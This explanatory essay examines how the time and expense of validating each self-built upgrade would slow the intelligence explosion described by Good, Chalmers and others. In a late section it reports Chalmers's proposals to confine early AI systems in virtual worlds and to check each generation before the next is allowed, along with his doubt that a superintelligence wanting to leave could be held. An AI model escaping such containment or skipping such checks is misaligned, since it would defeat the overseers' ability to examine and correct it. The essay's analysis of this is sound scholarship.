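# The cost of checking self-improvements in the classic arguments for an intelligence explosion

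## What it means to check an upgrade, and why the cost matters to the argument

An intelligence explosion is a series of improvements in which each system creates a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would end up far behind.

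The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument and included a condition that Good had left implicit: the sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Both versions go from what a machine could design to what it has designed, though a good deal of engineering separates the two. One generation is a full round of designing, building and accepting an improved system. It has four steps: the system proposes a change, builds it, checks it, and keeps or discards it. After a discard, the process starts over, so a single generation may include many failures before it produces anything better than the old system.

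Upgrade validation, or checking, means finding out whether a proposed change to an AI system does what its designer intended. The validation cost is the time, computation, data and failed attempts this takes. Failed attempts can easily make up most of this cost. If one proposal in ten is good, each accepted improvement takes about ten checks, nine of which show only that a proposal was bad.

A system could skip the check to save time, but this carries a risk specific to recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself or design its successor. A car maker that ships a bad car still has good engineers, but a system that accepts a bad change to its own design ability will be worse at designing the next change.

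A philosophical critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, splits the explosion claim into three components: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerated growth of that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Having to check every generation of machines can reduce the acceleration and so make the discontinuity less abrupt. It doesn't change which quantity is growing, and it may not change the final level of intelligence, since a slower sequence of improvements could still reach it.

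An upgraded system can disappoint by being less able than its designer hoped or by wanting the wrong things. The competence check is validation that the system is more capable and has not lost abilities. The goal check is validation that it still has the intended goals or values. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already kept these apart. He asked how a machine can recognize that it has improved its methods of classifying things, which is a question of competence, and only at the end of the lecture did he turn to aims, where he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise sets the AI's goals aside as a different and large discussion. The two checks bear on speed differently. A system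 that has lost ability is a slower designer, whereas one with the wrong goals may go on designing as fast as before, to everyone's regret. The competence check is therefore the subject of what follows, except where an author discusses only the goal check. (A system that cared about keeping its goals would have to pay for both.)

### Three ways to check

Suppose the proposal is a change to a learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model to fit its training data. To use made-up figures, the change cuts errors by a tenth on a small model that trains in an hour, but the intended successor is a large model that trains in three months. The change may help the large model just as much. It may also barely help, because the large model learns from its data what the change supplied to the small one, or it may do harm.

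A proof would settle the matter for every size of model at once, and would take mostly thought. But a theorem about the change needs assumptions about what models learn and from what data, and it misses whatever those assumptions leave out. Theorems can also be wrong, and Good's 1959 lecture gives an example. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron (an early artificial neural network), had tried to show mathematically that certain perceptrons come to sort stimuli into useful classes. By the account that reached Good, Rosenblatt then announced that his new mathematics superseded the old and was also incorrect. That left experiments as the main way to judge the machines, and as far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported them. He still thought the theorems worth attempting, because relying entirely on simulation could require a very large number of experiments, and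 correct theory would reduce that number considerably.

Testing on sample tasks takes less understanding and more computing. One might train the small model several times with and without the change, to rule out luck, then repeat the comparison at a few intermediate sizes and extrapolate. Each larger size takes more computing, and the extrapolation remains a guess until somebody trains the large model both ways, which takes three months on twice the hardware or six months on the same hardware. By then the check has used as much computing as building a second successor. Good guessed in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near some critical size. If anything like that is true, tests on small models are a poor guide to how a change will affect the large one.

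A test also misses whatever the sample leaves out. A perceptron was rumoured to tell squares from circles, and Good suggested that, after a large number of examples, each new square may cover much the same area as one the machine has already met, so it could pass without any concept of a square. Good raised a similar worry about chess in his 1965 paper. A program will sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he considered a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1440 distinct starting positions and makes memorized openings nearly worthless. Better tests are therefore possible, but someone has to notice what the current test misses and spend the resources to fix it.

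The remaining way to check an upgrade is to put the changed system to work and watch it. This catches faults that nobody thought to test for, but it takes as long as the work itself, its failures do real damage, and it can miss faults that are rare or slow to appear. Yudkowsky tells a relevant story, though not as an argument by analogy, about Enrico Fermi's uranium pile in Chicago, which produced the first man-made critical reaction in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so his team had neutron-absorbing rods in place when they added the 57th layer, and then drew one out inches at a time. Fermi predicted which pull would make the neutron count climb without levelling off, and the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky remarks that students there would have been in danger if Fermi had simply stacked bricks to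 see what would happen.

The pile's output also grew slowly. It doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same multiplication factor but only prompt neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Testing the pile was safe because Fermi had calculated where to slow down and because the reaction grew slowly enough to watch. An upgrade to an AI system may lack either advantage.

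### Clever designers and slow tests

Checking an upgrade gets harder when the designer is cleverer than the examiner who wrote the tests. This is normally the case in an intelligence explosion, because each successor is meant to be more capable than the system that examines it. If the old and new systems both answer every question correctly, the test cannot rank them. A clever designer also searches widely for changes that score well, and some of the changes it finds will score well for the wrong reason, even if the designer intends no deceit. The tests catch the tricks the examiner thought of, and a cleverer search is likely to find more tricks that the examiner missed.

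Still, judging is often easier than doing. A poor chess player can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by having them play a long match, and a clerk with a calculator can verify factors of a large number that he could never have found himself. Whether this holds for a given task depends on whether the task has a clear mark of success, a problem Good faced in 1959. He noted that when stimuli are points in a space that fall into clusters, a program can use a formula to measure how well a classification separates them. For more general stimuli he had no easy criterion, but he thought the machine would need some measure of a hypothesis's simplicity, even one far from optimal. Skill at designing intelligent systems presumably has a less clear mark of success than either kind of classification.

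A companion to the argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, depends heavily on whether checking speeds up when thinking does. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … comes to four years. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent, Chalmers reckons that infinitely many generations would fit into those four years if physics set no limits, though he grants that it does. But the total is four years only if every part of the design cycle shrinks along with the thinking time. If checking took a fixed week in each generation, infinitely many generations could not fit into four years.

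Some checks would clearly take less time. A faster thinker works through a proof sooner, and faster processors shorten a test on sample tasks. But Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and a system that has become more intelligent without becoming faster still waits three months for a three-month training run. Its greater intelligence can help it choose better experiments and need fewer of them, which is Good's point about theory again. Checking an upgrade through use in the world would probably speed up least, because it depends on how quickly crops grow, patients recover and customers complain.

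### Takeoff speed and the questions for each author

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far superhuman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

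The time needed for checking can turn a fast takeoff into a moderate one, even if every upgrade works the first time. Suppose the passage takes twenty generations, one after another. A fast takeoff lasting two days would leave under two and a half hours to build and check each generation. If the check alone takes a month, the twenty generations take at least twenty months.

*Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls a takeoff within hours or days "simply absurd" because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. This argument is weak because those projects have all had human staff, and the essay itself concedes that things might be somewhat different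 in the future. Kelly's argument is stronger, but someone still needs to name the slow process and show that every generation has to wait for it, and checking is an obvious candidate.

The classic texts span more than half a century. Good gave his lecture at IBM in December 1958 and published it in 1959. He drafted his better-known paper in 1963, revised it in 1964 and published it in 1965. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson debated at length about FOOM, their word for a fast, local rise of one AI system far above everything else. Chalmers's paper followed in 2010, Yudkowsky's in 2013 and Bostrom's book in 2014. The discussion below follows the order of the ideas rather than the dates, so Good's outline, Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's equation come before Yudkowsky's case for FOOM.

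An author may have left the cost of checking out quite innocently. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, and decades leave room for a great deal of checking, where a forecast of days leaves hardly any. An author may also have counted the cost under another name. Bostrom's growth equation divides the effort put into a system by its recalcitrance, meaning how strongly the system resists improvement, and a system that is hard to check might simply be a system with high recalcitrance. Each author therefore faces three questions:

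1. Does the author mention the cost of checking?
2. Does some other quantity in the argument contain it?
3. Does the speed that the author expects depend on the cost being small?

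## Good's ultraintelligent machine: experiment for the first, none for its successors

Good's 1965 argument takes up two sentences of a long paper that is mostly about neurons, memory and meaning. Good first infers that a machine superior to humans at every intellectual activity, including design, could design better machines. He then infers that this ability would lead to an intelligence explosion.

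An extract from James Barrat's book on AI, published by Gizmodo, calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". The inference that the machine could design better machines is nearly a proof. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is far better than they are at designing machines, so it can probably improve on their work, including itself. A small gap remains because the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and a machine might outdo every individual engineer but still fall short of the laboratory that built it. Good had already offered something like an answer in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that several machines could link up and act as one, with an advantage over human committees, which have to rely on speech.

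The inference to an explosion is weaker. Good's definition compares the machine only with people, so it leaves open whether the third machine improves on the second as much as the second improved on the first. Chalmers later added a premise to cover this. Good also infers what would happen from what the machine could design, and checking matters to this step.

By definition, the machine far surpasses people at the intellectual parts of checking, such as devising an experiment, deciding what would count as success and interpreting the results. But somebody also has to build the trial machine, train it and wait for the outcome. The definition covers only intellectual ability, so it doesn't limit how long those steps take.

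### How the first machine gets built

Good knew that building an intelligent machine would take experiments. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. Choosing the right parameters (the adjustable quantities in the design, such as the number of connections per neuron), and even the right design philosophy, would depend on "the usual scientific method of successive approximation", which uses speculation, theory and experiment. He expected speculation to have the largest share early on, and he did not apologize for how much of it his own paper contained.

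One experiment Good proposed would have cost fifty billion dollars, at the price of ten dollars per artificial neuron that he gives elsewhere in the paper. It concerned the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a word or idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second. The theory needs a brain to hold a very large number of distinct assemblies, and Good suspected that this was possible only because the cortex is thin. If mathematics could not settle the question, he suggested trying an artificial network 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across, after some smaller trials. That network would have had five billion neurons, which was his figure for the whole human cortex.

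An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good thought the most anyone would spend on the machine was a "millikeynes", or about £100 million. Even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". Good was joking, but the difficulty with checking is real, because backers would want evidence that the design works, and the best evidence is a working machine.

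A newly built network would also need training. Good compared this to teaching a child by reward and punishment, and he wanted the strength of each connection to change only occasionally, because otherwise the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. So a new design would have to go through a great many lessons before anyone could tell much about how good it was. Fast components would shorten each lesson, but until late in the training, a design that learns badly might look much like one that learns well.

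Good discusses successive approximation only for the first machine. Of the later ones, which ultraintelligent machines will design, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His modesty is reasonable, and he doesn't claim that the later machines will need no experiments. He may have thought the need too obvious to repeat, since he had called the method "usual". But his sentence about the explosion doesn't mention successive approximation, and adding it would change the claim. The sentence would then say that a better machine could follow once enough approximations had been made, and "unquestionably" would apply to the direction of change but not its speed.

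Good gave no reason to think that ultraintelligent designers would need no experiment, or so little that its duration would not matter. He held that theory reduces the amount of experiment, and a mind that far surpasses ours at theory ought to reduce it further. In his 1959 lecture, he also contrasted natural evolution, which is wasteful and blind, with artificial selection, which people can control intelligently. But a breeder who selects intelligently still has to raise the animals to find out which ones are worth keeping.

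### Ultraintelligence at double the price

If the 1965 paper counted the cost of checking under some other quantity, it would most likely be the cost of the machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In 1962 he had been even more hopeful, writing that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a baby, a further small percentage of the cost would buy that of the baby Newton, or better.

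The doubling is easiest to understand as the price of equipment, since twice as many artificial neurons cost about twice as much. It leaves out the work of finding the right parameters for the larger network, as well as any failed attempts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a human-level machine costs 100 million dollars and each attempt at the larger one costs 200 million. If four attempts fail and the fifth succeeds, the total is a billion dollars, ten times the price of the human-level machine. Reusing the components would save a good part of the money, but not the months spent training the failed networks.

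Good wrote that money and complication can be traded for ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion might do equally well. If that is right, a designer could skip some of the experiments on parameters by building a machine with ten thousand times as many components. Somebody would still have to educate that machine to find out whether its size had made up for the less careful design.

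Both cost estimates are for a step that people take before the explosion begins. There is no estimate for the steps that the machines take afterwards, so no estimate could implicitly include the cost of checking them.

### Fairthorne's warning about small experiments

The 1962 essay gives the fullest account of how the explosion would start. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money its builders could reach the level of a baby, and with slightly more, that of the baby Newton. After educating the machine, they would explain its construction to it and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. In the next sentence Good claims that science would then develop explosively, again using the word "unquestionably". He mentions no step in between where anyone builds the larger machine, educates it or finds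 out whether it works well.

The successor in this account is larger, and if a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". The 1965 paper has the same solution, with the machine acquiring new equipment. Adding to a machine that already works is probably safer than starting afresh if the additions are separate devices, such as a bigger store of documents, but it is less obviously safe if the machine's brain is enlarged.

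In a note to the essay, Good suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have problems of organisation it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why genius is allied to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, that geniuses and madmen have often been ill-treated in their youth and that a bigger head might make the human body top-heavy. These are fair reasons for doubting that human brains have already reached the limit. They give little reason to think that a machine much larger than any brain would avoid the problem, because none of the evidence comes from anything that size.

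In another note, Good reports a private warning from Robert Fairthorne, who worked on automatic document retrieval, that an experiment on an artificial neural net with too few components may be "very misleading". Fairthorne suggested an analogy with the scale effect in mechanical engineering and referred to the 1958 issue of the *Computer Journal* that carried his own article, *Automatic Retrieval of Recorded Information*.

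If an engineer doubles every length in a model bridge, its weight goes up eightfold but the cross-section of its beams only fourfold, so each square inch of beam carries twice the load. Because of this scale effect, the full-size bridge may collapse even though the model stands. Neural networks have a similar problem. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons learns well when each neuron connects to 100 others, a tenth of the total. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the designer can keep the number of connections at 100, so that each neuron reaches only a hundredth of the others. Or the designer can keep the proportion at a tenth, which gives each neuron 1,000 connections. The designer can't keep both the same, and can't tell from the small experiment which of them made the network learn.

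Fairthorne's warning is thus an early statement of the problem of validating a large successor by tests on a small model. Repeating the test reduces errors due to chance but not those due to the difference in size, so fifty trials make the experimenter very sure only about small networks. The worry persisted in Fairthorne's own field. Two decades later, Mushens (1982), in a thesis at Newcastle University, still questioned the assumption that results from small test collections of documents hold for large working databases.

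Good seems to have attached the warning to his estimate of what the first machine would cost. He included a version of it in the 1965 paper, where he wrote that even if we knew the parameters of the human cortex, we would need theory to scale them to a model with fewer components. Both passages are about the machine that people will build, but the warning applies at least as well to the machines that come after. If each machine designs a larger one, the existing machine is the small-scale model, and its success is evidence about networks of its own size. The designer at every generation is like an engineer with a sound model bridge. It may have a far better theory of scaling than we do, which would greatly weaken the warning, but it needs that theory again each time the size goes up.

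### Did Good give a schedule?

On a charitable reading, Good may have claimed only that an explosion would happen and left open how long it would take. If so, it is harmless that he did not count the time spent on checking.

His earliest remark on the subject fits this reading. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) reviewed a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree and suggested that a machine would probably pass from inferior to superior to man if it could do its own programming. He did not say how quickly this would happen. The review also repeats Hartree's remark that in some computers the adder is simple enough for the designer to include a second one to check every addition, so Good knew that checking can take extra hardware, at least for arithmetic. Alan Turing was less cautious in the same year. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*,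 a timeline of early arguments, quotes him as saying that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers".

The 1965 paper also fits the charitable reading. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he gave no dates for its successors. He wrote that a machine could "gradually" improve itself out of all recognition, which leaves time for as much checking as the improvements need.

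The 1962 essay is more awkward because it plainly makes a claim about pace. Good wrote that many of the most pressing problems, such as those of medicine and information retrieval, "would make giant strides every month", and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. But the claim is about the pace of science, which can advance every month even when every test is slow. If the machines ran 96 medical trials of four years each, with the starting dates spread evenly, two trials would finish every month. Successive machines cannot be developed in parallel like this, because nobody can ask the third machine for a design until the second one exists and works. If each took four years to build and check, a new generation would appear every four years, however many laboratories were available. Monthly strides in medicine are therefore compatible with a slow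 succession of machines, and Good does not say in the essay how fast the succession would be.

An associate editor of the volume was less confident than Good, even about science. In a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, the editor objects that some problems, such as psychical research, might take a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. Designing better machines would have been a more damaging example, because a delay there would delay the explosion itself.

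The charitable reading fits Good's 1959 lecture least well. Good said that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100,000,000, they could use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years to develop, with a range of 13 to 30. Yet he expected "only a very short transition period" between having no very good machine and having plenty of superb ones. He did not say how short, but he can hardly have meant as long as the 20 years he guessed for the first machine.

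His reason was that he thought a useful machine would need to reach a critical size. If so, the early machines would all be disappointing and the good ones would arrive together. But a critical size also makes checking harder, because a trial machine below it will be disappointing whether its design is good or bad. The designers would have to run their trials at full size, which would lengthen the work of each generation. Good considered only that a critical size would shorten the transition, which worried him. He urged more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he thought this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

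## Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the capacity to create a better system

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, names Chalmers among the philosophers who have defended the idea of an intelligence explosion at length. Good had moved in a single sentence from what a machine could design to what would happen. Chalmers split that sentence into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify the premise that fails. He also separated what a system can create from how long it takes to create it, which makes it easier to see what the cost of checking would change.

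Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

1. Equivalence: people will create AI before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

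Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban, or a machine's disposition against creating a successor.

Chalmers uses an induction to support the amplification premise, the step of his argument in which the explosion happens. He labels the first AI+ as AI(1) and its creator as AI(0), and he writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AI(n+1), is created by AI(n) and is at least δ more intelligent than AI(n). If every system in the series produces the next, the gains add up until one of the systems is AI++.

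To get from AI(n) to AI(n+1), Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which he considers the argument's most crucial assumption. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. So if AI(n) is at least δ more intelligent than its creator, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could. Since its creator created AI(n), AI(n) can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then adds that AI(n) will do so, absent defeaters.

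The induction would work equally well if every generation took a thousand years, and Chalmers points out that its conclusion leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than ours, so the later steps are likely to be much quicker than the step from humans to AI+. He doesn't ask whether every part of a step would speed up with the hardware.

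### Methods that are easy to improve

The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He notes that most of the premise follows immediately from this definition. If an extendible method produced AI, people will soon be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. The only open question is whether AI will come from such a method. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a better emulation only copies the brain more faithfully. Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible.

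Saying that a system can be "easily" improved already assumes that someone can find an improvement, build it and tell that it is an improvement, all with modest resources. If a learning algorithm has a thousand possible changes, of which ten help, and finding the ten requires a three-month training run for each change, then the algorithm can be improved, but not easily. Chalmers argues that an AI program, like almost every program so far, will be improvable in multiple respects. That is surely true, but ordinary programs are easy to improve partly because a programmer can often run the new version within minutes and see what has broken.

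Chalmers makes the same assumption in his 2012 reply to commentators. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that designing a system of more than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, "once one can experiment easily with the emulation". An emulated brain would be easier to experiment on than a living one, since the experimenter could copy it, alter the copy and compare the two. But if the alteration affects how the brain learns, the experimenter has to wait for the copy to learn something before comparing them.

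The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP is the hypothesis that a computer can quickly find an answer to any problem for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. Most computer scientists think it is false. If McDermott is right, extending a method is hard even when checking the result is quick. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, replied that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. He also mentions that the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication with the editors.

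Chalmers answered that he needs extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small, finite extension is enough. The extension premise therefore also holds up fairly well when checking takes a long time. A hundred failed attempts at three months each, one after another, would take 25 years, which is still within decades. But the later steps don't get that much time each, because all of them together have to fit into the next "soon after".

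### What a system has the capacity to create

Some people doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence. To accommodate them, Chalmers restated the argument for any measurable capacity G, such as programming ability. For a system x, G′(x) is the highest level of G that x has the capacity to create in another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if G′ is higher for us than our own G and if G′ then rises at least in proportion to G. Among the ever more capable systems that descend from us, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

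G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people create AI(1), whose G is δ times their own (δ is now a ratio). Then AI(1)'s G′ is also at least δ times theirs. People could create a system with AI(1)'s level of G, so AI(1) can create one with at least δ times that level. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

The argument depends on what counts as a capacity to create a better system. In a weak sense, a system can create something it cannot recognise as better, since a program that prints random code might print a superintelligence. But if that kind of luck counted, G′ would be enormous even for a very stupid machine, and the argument would not need the proportionality thesis. Chalmers rules this out in footnote 10, where he assumes that someone with a capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. The random printer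 has no such capacity. Neither does a designer that produces a thousand candidates and cannot tell them apart. It may well build the best one, but it has no reason to choose that one to design the next system.

So G′ has to include some skill at checking, which makes the proportionality thesis more demanding. A system with 10% more intelligence must be able both to produce designs that are 10% better and to identify them. Chalmers defends only the claim about producing designs. He observes that a relatively small difference in design capacity seems to make a large difference to what gets designed, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average human designs nothing of importance. The example would cover checking only if Turing had also been much better than other people at finding out whether his machines worked. He may have been, but Chalmers doesn't discuss it.

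Even when G′ includes the skill of checking, it leaves out the time checking takes. G′ is a maximum, and it is the same however long the system takes to reach it. Similarly, a thief who can try every combination has the capacity to open a four-digit lock, however long each try takes. At five seconds a try, the thief needs at most 10,000 tries, or about fourteen hours. If the lock took three months to show whether a combination was right, the thief might need 2,500 years.

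In another footnote, Chalmers mentions evolution as a possible example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he sets it aside because by "creation" he means a more direct mechanism. Evolution needs no step for recognising which systems are better, since whatever survives and breeds passes on its traits, but it took hundreds of millions of years to produce more intelligent ones.

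### Obstacles, defeaters and "soon after"

Chalmers lists three structural obstacles, which are reasons a self-amplifying capacity might not exist. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above ours. Humans may fall short of the takeoff point, where a system can create something more intelligent than itself. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He does not list the difficulty of telling whether a successor is better.

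That difficulty could still contribute to diminishing returns, which Chalmers thinks may be the most serious of the three structural obstacles. If a test gives noisy results, a designer needs roughly four times as many trials to detect a gain half as large, so a gain of 2.5% takes about sixteen times as many trials as one of 10%. With a fixed number of trials, the designer will miss more real improvements and accept more false ones as gains shrink. Returns would then diminish faster than the supply of good ideas.

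Chalmers also considers hill-climbing, in which a designer improves a system by small steps and may get stuck on a minor peak. He replies that intelligence space has so many dimensions that there will probably be another way up, and that a designer can also see a distant favourable area and leap to it. But a designer who can't tell in advance which steps lead up has to test the system after each one, and extra dimensions add directions to try as well as ways up. A leap saves steps, but it produces a system quite unlike the old one, so the old system's record is a poor guide and there is more to check.

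Chalmers comes closest to discussing the competence check when he describes what he calls correlation obstacles. These would arise if a capacity such as programming ability exploded but nothing else that people care about increased with it. He warns that a measure of intelligence that correlates well with certain abilities in humans may not do so in artificial systems. A test is such a measure, so a designer who relies on the test that worked for the last generation assumes that the correlation still holds for the next. The designer can find out whether it does only by doing more checking.

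The cost of checking could also count as a situational defeater, an unfavourable circumstance that prevents a system from using its capacity. Chalmers includes resource limitations, such as those of energy and money, among these defeaters, though he expects the energy he can foresee to last for many generations of AI+. Computer time for tests could be another limited resource. But the argument's conclusion is only that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", so if the cost of checking is a defeater, it cannot refute the argument however large it is. Chalmers tries to avoid making the argument too easy to defend in this way. He refuses to define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

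Chalmers concedes in his tenth footnote that a resource limitation can be classed either as a circumstance that keeps a system from using its capacity or as a sign that the system never had the capacity. He adds that "this will not matter much for our purposes". That is right if the purpose is to establish whether there will be superintelligence, because an opponent has to deny something either way. The classification matters much more for when superintelligence will arrive. If the cost of checking is a defeater, then "soon after, absent defeaters" is a forecast for a world in which checking takes no time or resources. If the cost is part of the capacity, it is absorbed into G′, which ignores time. Only the words "soon after" allow the cost to be treated as a delay and quantified.

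### Forty-nine generations

In Chalmers's example of a speed explosion, each machine is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. He credits the argument about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and quotes a short version from Yudkowsky's *Staring at the Singularity* (1996). Yudkowsky later marked that page obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

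Superintelligence needs only a finite number of the infinitely many generations that would fit into the four years. In his formal section, Chalmers considers a hundredfold increase in G as a possible requirement. At 10% per generation, that takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ about 107. The first generation takes two years to design and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all 49 take a fraction of a microsecond less than four years.

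The total design time hardly depends on the absurd speeds of the last few machines in this series. If speed stopped doubling after ten generations, each of the remaining 39 would take about seventeen hours to design, adding only about four weeks altogether.

Suppose that each generation also needs three calendar months of checking before it can start work on the next. The 49 checks take twelve and a quarter years, raising the total from four years to a little over sixteen. Designing takes as long as checking in the fourth generation and less in every later one. By the eleventh, the machine designs its successor in seventeen hours and then waits three months for the design to be checked. The totals for other checking times, all with made-up figures, are as follows.

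| Checking in each generation | Total checking over 49 generations | Total with design |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 years |
| Three months at first, then halving each time | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| One day | 7 weeks | 4.1 years |
| Three months | 12.25 years | 16.25 years |
| One year | 49 years | 53 years |
| Ten checks of three months, one after another | 122.5 years | 126.5 years |

Sixteen years fits Chalmers's official claim that AI++ will come within decades of AI+. It is too long for "within years", which he thought would not be unreasonable, and far too long for "within days", which he says some people would suggest. The last row doesn't fit even the official claim, because its designer gets only one proposal in ten right and has to test them one at a time. A large population of AI researchers, which Solomonoff also foresaw, could test all ten at once and finish in three months,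 with ten times the equipment.

If the check consists of running programs on the machine's own processors, it should take less time as they speed up, as in the second row, and checking then adds only six months. The check would keep taking three months only if the computation it required grew as fast as processor speed, for instance because each successor needed twice as much training as the last, or if it had to wait for something outside the computer.

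Chalmers's argument about speed includes such a wait, because its machines design new processors, and a factory has to make at least one before anybody can be sure that the design works. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a commentary that agrees with Chalmers on almost everything, pictures a society of programs sending blueprints for better computers to robots in real factories. The robots may get quicker too, and simulation can catch many faults before manufacture, so such a check could well take less than three months. But it would have to take only about a day for checking to make as little difference as it does in the third row.

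Machines could do without the factories by improving only their programs, but their speed would then stop doubling. If each generation took two years to design, 49 generations would take 98 years, not counting the time spent checking them. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources is implausible, even with better algorithms.

### The checks Chalmers did discuss

Chalmers wrote a good deal about verification, almost all of it about the goals of AI systems. He writes that people will want to verify that these systems are benign before giving them free access to our world. He proposes creating the early systems in virtual worlds, where people can watch how they behave in many environments. Many cycles of improvement might take place inside such a world. He doubts that a virtual world could hold an AI++ that wanted to leave, but thinks it offers reasonable protection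 in the early stages.

Chalmers does account for some of the computing demands of keeping a system in a virtual world. The system can run no faster than the computer that runs the world, and simulating something like an entire physical world would take a lot of computation. He expects these limits to restrain an explosion, which he thinks need not be bad because it would give people time to examine the early systems.

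He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion". Its designers would give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. Chalmers says that checking each generation this way might slow the explosion significantly. If people took a year over each generation, the series in the illustration would take 53 years.

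But Chalmers treats the delay as a precaution that people may choose, and he expects competition to push them towards omitting such precautions. A system might also skip checking its successor's goals, for example if saving the world in a crisis required creating a powerful successor before there was time to get its values just right. He does not discuss a machine that needs time to find out whether its successor is cleverer.

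### The commentaries

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to the paper, and Chalmers replied to 26 of them in 2012. Neither he nor the guest editor, in *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), reports an objection about the cost of testing a new design, though one respondent, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had worked on such testing. His Gödel machines change their own code only after proving the change useful.

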